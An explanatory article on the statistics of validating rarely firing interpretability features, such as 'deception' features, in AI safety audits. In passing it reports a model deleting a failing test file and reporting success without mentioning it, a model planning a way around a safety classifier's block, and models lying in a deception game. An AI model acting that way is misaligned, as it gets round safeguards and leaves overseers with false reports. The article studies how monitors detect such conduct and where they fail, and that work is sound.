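# How much data it takes to validate rarely firing features in AI safety audits

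## Rarely firing features and the three questions an audit asks of them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and researchers look for patterns in those numbers that a person can understand. Much recent work has focused on features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that each seem to go with one recognisable subject, such as a particular bridge, a programming error or a lie.

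If a feature tracks deception or knowledge of biological weapons, a safety auditor could measure how strongly it fires during testing or everyday use and learn something that the model's visible text does not reveal. But some of the features with the most alarming labels fire on only a handful of inputs in millions. The auditor then has to judge what the feature means from a few dozen examples, and the inputs on which it did not fire are far too many for anyone to read. How much data the auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to establish.

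### How a feature gets its label

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, the activations. Single entries in that vector (neurons) tend to respond to many unrelated things at once, so reading them one by one rarely helps. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites the vector in more legible terms. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Their encoder computes one number per feature:

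f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

Here x is the activation vector, and training sets w_i and b_i. The result is the feature's activation, which stays at zero unless x points far enough in the direction w_i. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of feature directions d_i plus a constant m:

x̂ = m + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Training requires no predefined list of concepts. It minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of the feature activations. The penalty makes the activations sparse, so nearly all features are exactly zero for any given token.

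A feature fires on a token when its activation is above zero, or above a higher threshold that the auditor picks. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in all three fewer than 300 features fired on the average token. Rare firing is therefore a result of the design, and in the largest SAE the average feature fired on fewer than one token in 100,000.

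Researchers label features afterwards, using the texts that activate each one most. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each feature with examples from its 20 strongest texts. With millions of features, a language model has to read the texts, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the basic method. The researcher gives a language model some texts on which the feature's value is high and some on which it is low, and asks what the high ones share. To score the answer, a language model marks whether the proposed concept is present in each of a set of texts, and the researcher measures how well those marks agree with the feature's actual values. Peng and colleagues distinguish a feature, which is a number that a network computes, from a concept, which is a quality that a text has or lacks, put into ordinary language. A label is a guess that a particular feature corresponds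 to a particular concept.

Templeton and colleagues found features with alarming labels, including "treacherous turns", "biding time / hiding strength", secrecy and developing biological weapons. One of the texts that most strongly activate the treacherous turns feature is a complaint about companies that bring in advertising once they dominate their market. Several of those for biding time read like dialogue from revenge dramas. The researchers trained these SAEs on data that contained no conversations in the format that users and the model share. The labels therefore rest on human writing about scheming, and an auditor who applies them to a chat model's own conduct is extrapolating.

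### Five quantities from one table

Take any unit of text, whether a token or a whole conversation. Either the feature fires on it or it doesn't, and a judge (a person or another model) either finds the concept in it or doesn't. Every unit falls into one of four cells:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature fires** | a (true positives) | b (false positives) |
| **Feature silent** | c (false negatives) | d (true negatives) |

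With N units in total, the quantities an audit needs are these:

- Firing rate = (a + b) / N, the share of units on which the feature fires.
- Prevalence = (a + c) / N, the share of units in which the concept is present, whether or not the feature fires.
- Precision = a / (a + b). Of the units on which the feature fires, this is the share that contain the concept.
- Sensitivity = a / (a + c). Of the units that contain the concept, this is the share on which the feature fires.
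- A false negative is any single unit in cell c: the concept is there and the feature is silent.

These numbers mean little without a stated unit. A feature that fires on one token in a million can fire in as many as one in 500 conversations of 2,000 tokens each. The numbers also depend on the activation threshold. Templeton and colleagues found that weak activations matched a feature's label less well than strong ones, so a higher threshold tends to improve precision, but it cannot improve sensitivity because it only removes firings. In some audits the threshold also sets the firing rate. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's published account of a model's testing), Anthropic describes taking each feature's maximum activation over a training transcript and flagging the transcript if that maximum reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Under such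 a rule, each feature flags about one ordinary transcript in a hundred, however rare its concept is.

Precision here always means a / (a + b) and sensitivity always means a / (a + c), but papers use these terms differently. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for what the list above calls precision, although in medical statistics specificity is d / (b + d). Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, a comparison of 18 metrics, use "recall" for a / (a + b) and "precision" for a / (a + c), the reverse of the usage here, because they treat the label as the predictor and the firing as the thing to predict. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use "sensitivity" for the probability that a feature fires on texts resembling the ones that already activate it, which is a narrower target than all the deception in a log.

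Oikarinen and colleagues also give a small example of why one number is never enough. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron fires on the first three. The right label is "pet". If someone labels it "animal" instead, precision is perfect, because every picture on which the neuron fires shows an animal. The mistake shows up only in sensitivity, which is 50 percent because the neuron fires on three of the six animals. In the same way, a feature that fires only on betrayals in crime fiction would have perfect precision under the safety label "deception", because each of those texts contains deception, but it would be useless for catching a model that misleads its users.

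### What an auditor wants to know

An auditor can ask three things of a feature:

- Does it mean what its label says? (precision)
- What does it miss? (sensitivity)
- Can the behaviour be ruled out? (an upper bound on prevalence)

Precision is the easiest of these to check, because all the evidence is in the top row of the table. The auditor collects the firings and has a judge read them. Templeton and colleagues did this for four features with plain meanings, using Claude 3 Opus to rate roughly 1,000 activations of each against a rubric. A rare feature may have far fewer firings to collect, but the auditor can find them by recording when the feature fires.

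Measuring sensitivity requires cell c, the texts that fit the label but on which the feature stays silent, and the feature's firings can't be used to find them. Templeton and colleagues reported more difficulty here, both because it is hard to produce texts about a concept without bias and because a feature may stand for something narrower than its label, in which case it will stay silent on many texts that fit the label. They made one basic check, confirming that their Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and left the rest to future work. Tian and colleagues show why sensitivity matters with the example of a feature for harmful requests. If it fires on all such requests, studying it can reveal how the model handles them in general, but if it fires on an arbitrary subset, the researcher has learned only about that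 subset.

Ruling a behaviour out is a claim about prevalence, and in practice it never means showing that prevalence is zero. It means putting an upper bound on it, the highest rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence (95 percent unless otherwise noted). The table shows how such a bound depends on the other two quantities. Cell a, as a share of all units, can be written in two ways:

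firing rate × precision = prevalence × sensitivity

and therefore

prevalence = (firing rate × precision) / sensitivity

The numerator can be estimated from only the units on which the feature fired, but the denominator, sensitivity, cannot. If the feature never fires in the log, the numerator is zero, but prevalence may not be. If the feature cannot detect the behaviour, sensitivity is also zero, so the fraction is undefined and prevalence could have any value.

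A less extreme case makes the same point. Suppose that a log contains 50 deceptive conversations and that the feature catches or misses each one independently. If its sensitivity is 90 percent, the chance that it misses all 50 is negligible, so silence would be excellent evidence against there being 50 of them. If its sensitivity is 1 percent, it misses all 50 about 60 percent of the time, and silence is close to worthless. The auditor sees the same empty list in both cases. (How many samples it takes to turn a known sensitivity into a bound is a matter of counting theory.)

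This problem has already come up in a real audit. During training, Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file after its fix had broken the test, and it later reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic's researchers applied a second tool, which translates activations into short English descriptions, and those descriptions mentioned a grader on roughly a tenth of the tokens. A feature for self-aware rule-breaking also fired, but no feature for awareness of a grader did. The researchers trusted the descriptions and suspected that the SAE might be too small to have learned the relevant feature. That reading seems sensible, but the describing tool can invent details, and the features alone could not settle the disagreement because their sensitivity had not been measured. SAEs can also miss features in other settings. On synthetic data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse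 Autoencoders* (2026) found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of them.

### Discussing deception, representing it and deceiving

For deception, "the concept is present" can mean several things. A conversation may discuss deception, as when a user asks for a summary of a spy novel. The model may represent something as deceptive, including its own action, meaning that its activations carry that information. Or the model may deceive the user. Templeton and colleagues similarly warned, about their own findings, that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

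Cell b fills with cases in which a feature fires because the model is discussing a behavior rather than doing it. When Anthropic's reviewers sorted flagged transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview, they had to throw out whole clusters in which a feature fired because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it.

What a model represents can also differ from what it does. In one coding session, a safety classifier blocked Claude Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired as it wrote out the plan. However, the English descriptions of its activations presented the workaround as legitimate, and Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the circumvention itself rather than a judgement that it was wrong. Developers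 do infer such judgements from model internals. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for its later model Mythos 5 reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware, during some reckless actions, that the actions are transgressive.

For sensitivity, the worrying case is a model that deceives while its "deception" features do not fire. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with a game modelled on the party game Secret Hitler. Each model received a made-up transcript in which it secretly led a faction that would lose if exposed, and the other players demanded to know its allegiance. All 38 models tested lied at least once. The paper then examined such lies with GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not fire in most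 of the examples. Only one feature, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

This shows that a feature labeled as deception may not fire when a model says something false to win, but it doesn't provide an estimate of sensitivity. Each model played between 2 and 30 games, and the authors call their findings preliminary. The features could have failed to fire because their automatic labels were wrong or because the SAE had no feature for this sort of lying.

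Other results suggest that the information is often there in some form. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) selected the two SAE features at each layer that differed most between truthful and deceptive instructions, and found some that were strongly active under one kind and nearly inactive under the other. Choosing features by their behaviour rather than their labels probably helped. But the features may track being told to lie, since the instructions differed between the two conditions. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared deception classifiers built on SAE features with classifiers built on raw activations in Gemma-2-27B. The SAE versions were generally equal or slightly worse, so the SAE had kept most of the signal but had not made it easier to find.

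A single feature is a much weaker detector than a classifier that draws on many. In a 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on activations from labelled examples, was nearly perfect even on jailbreaks absent from its training data. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. An audit that relies on one feature with a promising label is using the method that did worst in that comparison.

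It can also be hard to judge whether a model is being deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model may be carrying out a trained reflex with no aim of making Alice believe anything. They also doubt whether a model playing a deceptive character is deceiving anyone, which bears directly on the Secret Agenda game. Two careful reviewers who answered these questions differently would fill in the four cells differently from the same transcripts.

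### A log of 10 million conversations

Suppose an auditor has a log of 10 million conversations between users and a deployed model. A feature labeled "deception" fires in 200 of them. Reviewers read all 200 and confirm that in 150 the model set out to mislead the user. In the other 50, the feature fired for some other reason, perhaps because the user had asked about a famous fraud.

Each cell is a count of conversations, assuming for now that the reviewers' verdicts are correct. Cell a then holds 150 conversations and cell b holds 50. The remaining 9,999,800 belong to c and d. Nobody has read any of them, and the 200 firings don't show how many belong in each cell.

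## Counting theory: how many samples a rare event needs

The auditor could start by drawing a random sample of the 9,999,800 unread conversations and having reviewers check it for deception. If they find none, the remaining conversations may still contain some, and a short calculation gives the largest amount compatible with that result.

### The rule of three

If a share p of the conversations are deceptive, one random draw is clean with probability 1 − p, and N independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)^N. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper bound is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to 5 percent:

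(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call it the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made it widely known in medicine with their 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because some surgeons claimed no deaths in their series of operations. They advised that zero complications in n patients is compatible with a risk of up to 3/n when n is greater than 30.

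The 95 percent describes the procedure. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean run would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what the auditor believed beforehand, so it may not be 95 percent.

Papers use different confidence levels, so their bounds are not always comparable. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models on templated maths problems. For a model with no failures in a million evaluations, it reports an upper bound of 5.3 in a million, which matches a two-sided 99 percent interval. The rule of three gives 3 in a million for the same result.

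If the auditor reads 3,000 conversations from the log and finds no deception, the upper bound on the deception rate is 0.1 percent, or about 10,000 of the unread conversations. The feature caught 150 cases, so its sensitivity could be as low as 1.5 percent. To show that the feature catches at least half of the deception in the log, the auditor has to bound the missed cases at 150, which takes about 200,000 readings with no deception found.

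The same arithmetic gives the sample an auditor needs when the behaviour does occur at some low rate:

| True rate | Units needed to see at least one event with 95 percent probability | Units needed for about 100 events | Events expected in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^4 | 30,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10^6 | 3 million | 100 million | 10 |
| 1 in 10^8 | 300 million | 10 billion | 0.1 |

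The table includes a column for 100 events because seeing an event once is not enough to estimate its rate precisely. A count of k rare events has a standard error of about √k, so its relative error is about 1/√k, or 10 percent at 100 events. The 95 percent interval is then about ±20 percent, and narrowing it to ±10 percent takes about 384 events.

At a rate of 1 in 10^8, the 10-million-conversation log probably contains no events. At two minutes per conversation, a person would need around 5,000 working years to read 300 million conversations. These numbers apply to simple random sampling. Stratified, case-control and importance sampling can reduce them by selecting more carefully which conversations to read. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same formula to ordinary software and finds that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes roughly three billion failure-free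 runs.

### Using the feature as the search tool

The feature has already scanned all 10 million conversations, and that counts for something if the auditor knows its sensitivity. Suppose it fires on a deceptive conversation with probability s, and reviewers find that none of its firings is a real case. A random conversation yields a confirmed case with probability p × s, so the bound on p becomes

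p ≤ 3 / (N × s)

In a scan of 10 million conversations, the bound is about 3.3 in 10 million if sensitivity is 90 percent and 300 in 10 million if it is 1 percent. The scan takes the same work either way, so measuring or improving sensitivity can be more useful than collecting a longer log.

In practice, the auditor only has an estimate of s. Suppose the feature fired on all 30 deceptive test conversations. To keep 95 percent confidence overall, the auditor can split the 5 percent risk of error equally between estimating sensitivity and bounding prevalence. Sensitivity is then at least 0.025^(1/30), or 88 percent, and the bound on prevalence rises slightly, to about 4.2 in 10 million. A larger problem is that the test conversations may not resemble deception in the log, which the formula does not account for.

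### How much a clean result should change the auditor's mind

An upper bound doesn't tell the auditor how strongly a clean result favours one rate over another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for safety benchmarks by comparing two hypotheses: that a model's harm rate is p, and that it is only r × p, for example half as high. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one:

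Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − r × p)]^n

AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts. Getting no harmful outputs on all 520 is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5 percent than if it is 1 percent, which is good evidence for the lower rate. When the two candidate rates are 0.05 and 0.1 percent, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower one. At these rates, a single harmful output would be stronger evidence for the higher rate than a clean result is for the lower.

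Reaching a given ratio Λ takes about −ln Λ / (p(1 − r)) prompts. A tenfold shift in the odds between p and half of p takes 458 prompts when p is 1 percent and about 4.6 million when p is one in a million. Kaur calculates that below a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean run of 100,000 independent prompts shifts the odds less than twofold. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

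If the acceptable alternative is that the behaviour never happens, r is zero, and a twentyfold shift needs 3/p prompts, which is the rule of three. The same shift takes considerably more prompts when r is half of p, so an auditor who wants to show that a model deceives half as often as its predecessor needs more data than one who only wants to rule out a particular rate.

### Precision from a few dozen firings

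Precision needs far fewer readings, because the auditor reads only the conversations on which the feature fired. If reviewers label n firings and all of them are correct, the argument behind the rule of three runs the other way and gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/n):

| Firings labelled, all correct | Lower bound on precision |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74 percent |
| 30 | 90 percent |
| 59 | 95 percent |
| 299 | 99 percent |

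An example from software engineering is *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), in which language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal modelling language. All 604 cases ended without errors, which gives a lower bound of 99.51 percent on the success rate. The paper limits that figure to cases drawn from the same mixture of prompts and models. Precision measured on firings in web text would need a similar limit before anyone applied it to chat logs.

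Reviewers confirmed 150 of the 200 firings in the auditor's log. Because they read every firing, the precision within this log is exactly 75 percent if their verdicts are right. For future conversations of the same kind, the Wilson interval for precision runs from about 69 to 80 percent.

Often the auditor has a standard in mind and wants to know whether the feature meets it. Suppose that a precision of 90 percent would make a feature useful and 75 percent would not. The auditor fixes a number of firings to label and a maximum number of errors, chosen so that a feature with 75 percent precision passes less than 5 percent of the time. Statistical power is then the probability that a feature with 90 percent precision passes. The exact binomial probabilities are:

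| Firings labelled | Errors allowed | 75 percent feature passes | 90 percent feature passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2.4 percent | 39 percent |
| 30 | 3 | 3.7 percent | 65 percent |
| 50 | 7 | 4.5 percent | 88 percent |

Ten firings are too few for any such test, because a feature that is right 75 percent of the time will get all ten right 5.6 percent of the time. With 20 firings, the auditor would reject most good features. Around 50 firings are enough for a reasonable test, so a feature that has fired only a dozen times in the whole log has too few to be tested this way.

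Comparing two features with each other takes more, since both precisions are uncertain. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, the usual formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 97 firings per feature

The number of samples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of that difference. In a worked example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), detecting a gap of 3 percentage points between two language models takes 969 questions, even when both models answer the same questions to reduce noise.

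### Firings that come in clusters

All of these formulas assume independent draws, but firings are rarely independent. A feature that fires on one sentence of a crime novel will probably fire on the next, and if the label is wrong for one, it is probably wrong for both. Conversations cluster too, because one user may send the same request fifty times.

Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect. If firings come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two firings from the same group, then

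design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

and the effective sample size is n divided by the design effect. Suppose that the auditor's 200 firings come from 40 users with five conversations each, and that ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the 200 firings carry as much information as 67 independent ones. The interval for precision widens from 69–80 percent to about 63–84 percent.

Miller measured the problem on real benchmarks by comparing ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which account for correlations within each group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 9, so the test provides about as much information as roughly 1,030 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. Auditors therefore have to measure the ratio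 on their own data rather than assume a typical value.

If every observed firing of a rare feature is correct, the firings don't vary, so ρ can't be estimated and both kinds of standard error are zero. It is safer to use the number of documents, rather than firings, as the sample size n. Thirty correct firings from thirty documents support a precision of at least 90 percent. If all thirty come from one document and must be either all correct or all wrong, n is 1 and the lower bound is 5 percent.

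Running the same prompt repeatedly has a similar limit. In an example of Miller's, where questions vary evenly from very hard to very easy, a second answer to each question reduces the variance by a third, and no number of repeats reduces it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Repeats are still useful because a single run is noisy. The paper *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

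### Judges that make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the judge is always right. Suppose a language model judges all 10 million conversations, of which 100 are truly deceptive. It recognises 90 percent of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the honest ones. Even with this impressive accuracy, it flags about 90 deceptive conversations and 10,000 honest ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, so treating every flag as a real case would overestimate prevalence about a hundredfold.

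If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, there is a standard repair, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Write q for the share of conversations that the judge flags, s for the judge's sensitivity and f for its false-positive rate. Flags come from both kinds of conversation, so q = p × s + (1 − p) × f. Solving for the true prevalence gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

On average this recovers the 100 cases. In any one log, however, the number of false alarms varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 100, which is as large as the number of cases the auditor is trying to estimate. The estimate is also off by about 110 conversations if the true false-positive rate f is 0.101 percent and the auditor uses 0.100. Measuring f that precisely would take around 10 million conversations already known to be honest, as many as the log contains.

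The correction works much better on firings, where the concept is common. The same judge would confirm about 135 of the 150 real cases and almost none of the other 50. That gives a raw precision of 67.5 percent, which the formula corrects to 75 percent. The false-positive rate may well be higher on firings than on ordinary conversations, because text that activates a deception feature is more likely to look deceptive to a judge. The auditor should therefore measure that rate on firings.

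A second judge can reread the 10,090 flagged conversations. How much this helps depends almost entirely on how correlated its errors are with the first judge's. If the errors were independent, about 81 real cases and 10 false alarms would remain. But two language models reading the same misleading text may make the same mistake, in which case most of the 10,000 false alarms would remain.

### A million features at once

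Auditors usually start with many features. For example, they may compare deceptive and honest transcripts to find features that fire more on the deceptive ones. In an SAE with a million features, some will show striking differences by chance alone.

If a feature unrelated to deception fires on ten transcripts from a set that is half deceptive and half honest, the probability that all ten are deceptive is 1 in 2^10, or about 1 in 1,000. Among a million such features, roughly 980 would fire only on deceptive transcripts. A reviewer who saw just one of them would probably be convinced that it detects deception.

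The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With a million features, an error rate of 5 percent becomes 5 in 100 million. A feature that fires only on deceptive transcripts then needs 25 firings to pass, against 5 if the auditor had tested it alone. Many of the rarest features have fewer than 25 firings, so they could not pass even if every firing were on a deceptive transcript.

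A milder standard is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of chance hits among the features the auditor reports. Suppose 100 of the million features track deception, and a test detects 80 percent of them while passing 1 in 1,000 of the others. The auditor then reports 80 real features and about 1,000 false ones, so about 93 percent of the list is wrong. In the usual procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, the auditor ranks the M features from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the feature were irrelevant). The auditor then finds the last rank k where the p-value is at most k × Q/M, where Q is the share of false hits the auditor will tolerate, and keeps every feature up to that rank.

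The auditor can also choose candidate features on one set of transcripts and test them on a fresh set. If 980 candidates survive the first stage, each needs 15 firings on the fresh data, all on deceptive transcripts, to pass a Bonferroni-corrected test. That is fewer than 25, but the first stage has already used some of the rare firings.

Checking results repeatedly as data comes in can raise the same problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) studies a tester who keeps sampling sessions and wants to bound the total probability of unseen kinds of failure at every step. In 1,000 simulated evaluations of 3,000 sessions each, it computes both a bound that stays valid whenever the tester stops and an older bound with a Bonferroni correction for all 3,000 looks. The rule of three needs no correction while the count stays at zero, because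 it fails only if the first event comes later than 3/p draws, which has a 5 percent chance however often the auditor looks. But an auditor who sees an event and keeps sampling until the numbers improve does need a correction.

### What software engineers concluded about extreme reliability

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants needed samples this large decades before anyone audited a language model. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call this requirement reasonable, because it still leaves about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They ask whether anyone could show that a program meets it.

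They assumed that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate and gave the observer a prior meant to represent complete ignorance of that rate. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To get even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the tester would first have to observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

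In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from the same year, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion using classical statistics. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Finding and fixing bugs does not solve this problem. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

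Redundancy does not remove the need for large samples. If three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails on one input in a million, then at least two would fail together on only about 3 inputs in 10^12 if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can establish independence without testing for joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. An auditor who multiplies the miss rates of two deception features, or the error rates of two judges, is making the same assumption of independence.

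It can be easier to collect enough samples from a language model than from a flight computer. Butler and Finelli conceded that a system which handles inputs slowly in use but quickly in testing could be certified in feasible time. A service with 100 million conversations a day produces in three days the 300 million needed for a rate of 1 in 10^8. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible, but added that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test oracle, the mechanism that decides if an output is correct, can be trusted. In a deception audit the oracle is the judge, and if its false-positive rate is 0.1 percent, that is 100,000 times the 1 in 10^8 rate the auditor wants to measure.

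### What prior evidence can save

The main reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) quantify this for self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Under the classical calculation, the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that they do no worse.

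Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, for example 90 percent confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. The method then searches all the prior distributions that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. With no failures, the worst case puts probability θ on the ambitious target ε and the rest just above p, the rate to be ruled out. To reach 95 percent confidence, the number of failure-free miles has to be about

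n = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

The requirement is 476 million miles with θ at 10 percent, about 273 million at 50 percent, which is close to the rule-of-three figure, and 69 million at 90 percent, a quarter of the classical figure. At 95 percent it falls to zero because the assessor already has the confidence that the test was meant to provide.

The saving is real, but it depends on θ, which has to be justified. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest relying on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify separately, and on how often similar systems with similar verification turned out to be sound. Littlewood and Strigini had been sceptical of track records. If a method has succeeded on all n products so far, an observer who began with no opinion should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding on the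 next, so eight successes out of eight would give 90 percent. But this calculation requires knowing that each past product reached the extreme reliability in question, and the new product must resemble the old ones. They thought similar limits applied to formal proofs, which are about a description of the system that may not match the system in use.

Researchers disagree about whether pessimism is the right policy. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that analysts should put everything they know into the prior, because a deliberately high bound can cause bad decisions when it enters a later calculation. Zhao and colleagues reply, in effect, that people rarely know enough to specify a whole distribution, and that when the data contain no failures, the assumptions they add to complete it can determine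 the answer. The conservative approach seems safer for an audit meant to catch a developer's mistakes, since the developer often supplies the prior.

Both approaches need the tests to be informative. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allowed for some doubt about independence and found that a long run of tests without failures can eventually reduce confidence. In their example, an assessor is 75 percent sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000 and wants to show that it fails on at most one in 10,000. Confidence rises at first, then declines as the run grows, because it becomes more plausible that the test cases are too easy or that the oracle is missing failures.

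If the system might be perfect, with a failure rate of exactly zero, confidence levels off instead of declining. For an assessor who assigns a 70 percent probability to perfection and a 10 percent probability to positively correlated tests, their formula gives a ceiling of 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5 percent, however long the test runs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends the worst-case method to the probability that software will run without failure in future.

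A feature that never fires also produces this kind of clean run, so a longer log would not show whether the feature can detect the deception at all. To test that, the auditor needs conversations in which the model is known to deceive. Even a few dozen would help, because if the feature stays silent on all 30, its sensitivity to that kind of deception is at most about 10 percent.

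## Sampling theory: stratified, case-control and importance sampling

The deception feature caught 150 cases in the auditor's log and stayed silent on 9,999,800 conversations. If reviewers read n of the silent ones at random and find no deception, the rule of three gives

missed cases ≤ 3 × 9,999,800 / n

sensitivity ≥ 150 / (150 + missed cases)

| Silent conversations read, no deception found | Missed cases still possible | Lowest sensitivity still possible |
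|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 percent |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 13 percent |
| 200,000 | 150 | 50 percent |
| 1.8 million | 17 | 90 percent |

At two minutes per conversation, the last row is about 30 years of work for one person.

Finding a single case also leaves the sensitivity uncertain. If one of the 3,000 conversations is deceptive, it represents about 3,300 in the log, and the estimated sensitivity is 4 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.8 to 64 percent, because a count of one is compatible with a wide range of true rates.

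The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many real cases the auditor has, and random sampling yields few when cases are rare. Holtman, Berger and colleagues give a medical example in *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations*. About 1 percent of children who see a family doctor with chronic stomach symptoms have inflammatory bowel disease, so a study needs 6,146 children to get about 61 cases. If a test catches 49 of the 61, its sensitivity is 80 percent, give or take 10 points. If 1 in 100,000 conversations were a real case, an auditor would need to sample about 6.1 million to get 61 cases.

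### Verification bias

Suppose the reviewers read only the 200 firings. Then every deceptive conversation they know about is one the feature caught, so the feature's sensitivity appears to be 150 out of 150. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises whenever people who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination than people who test negative.

Reading a few silent conversations as well does not remove the bias unless the auditor also corrects for how few they were. With one case found among 3,000, the raw figure is 150/151, or 99 percent. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Write n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of firing and silent conversations in the log, and p₁ and p₀ for the shares that reviewers found deceptive among those they read. Then

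sensitivity = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

which gives 150 / (150 + 3,333), or 4 percent.

The correction can be large in real studies too. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) applies it to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had an ultrasound stress test for coronary artery disease. Doctors then examined the arteries of 62.5 percent of those who tested positive and 6.9 percent of those who tested negative. The test had detected 74.1 percent of coronary artery disease cases among the examined patients, but the corrected figure is 24.0 percent.

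This bias does not affect precision, which is calculated only from the firings. In a hypothetical example from Alonzo, doctors verify all the positive tests and a tenth of the negative ones. This raises the apparent sensitivity from 80 to 98 percent but leaves precision at 47 percent. An auditor can therefore estimate precision soundly from a set of readings that gives a badly biased estimate of sensitivity.

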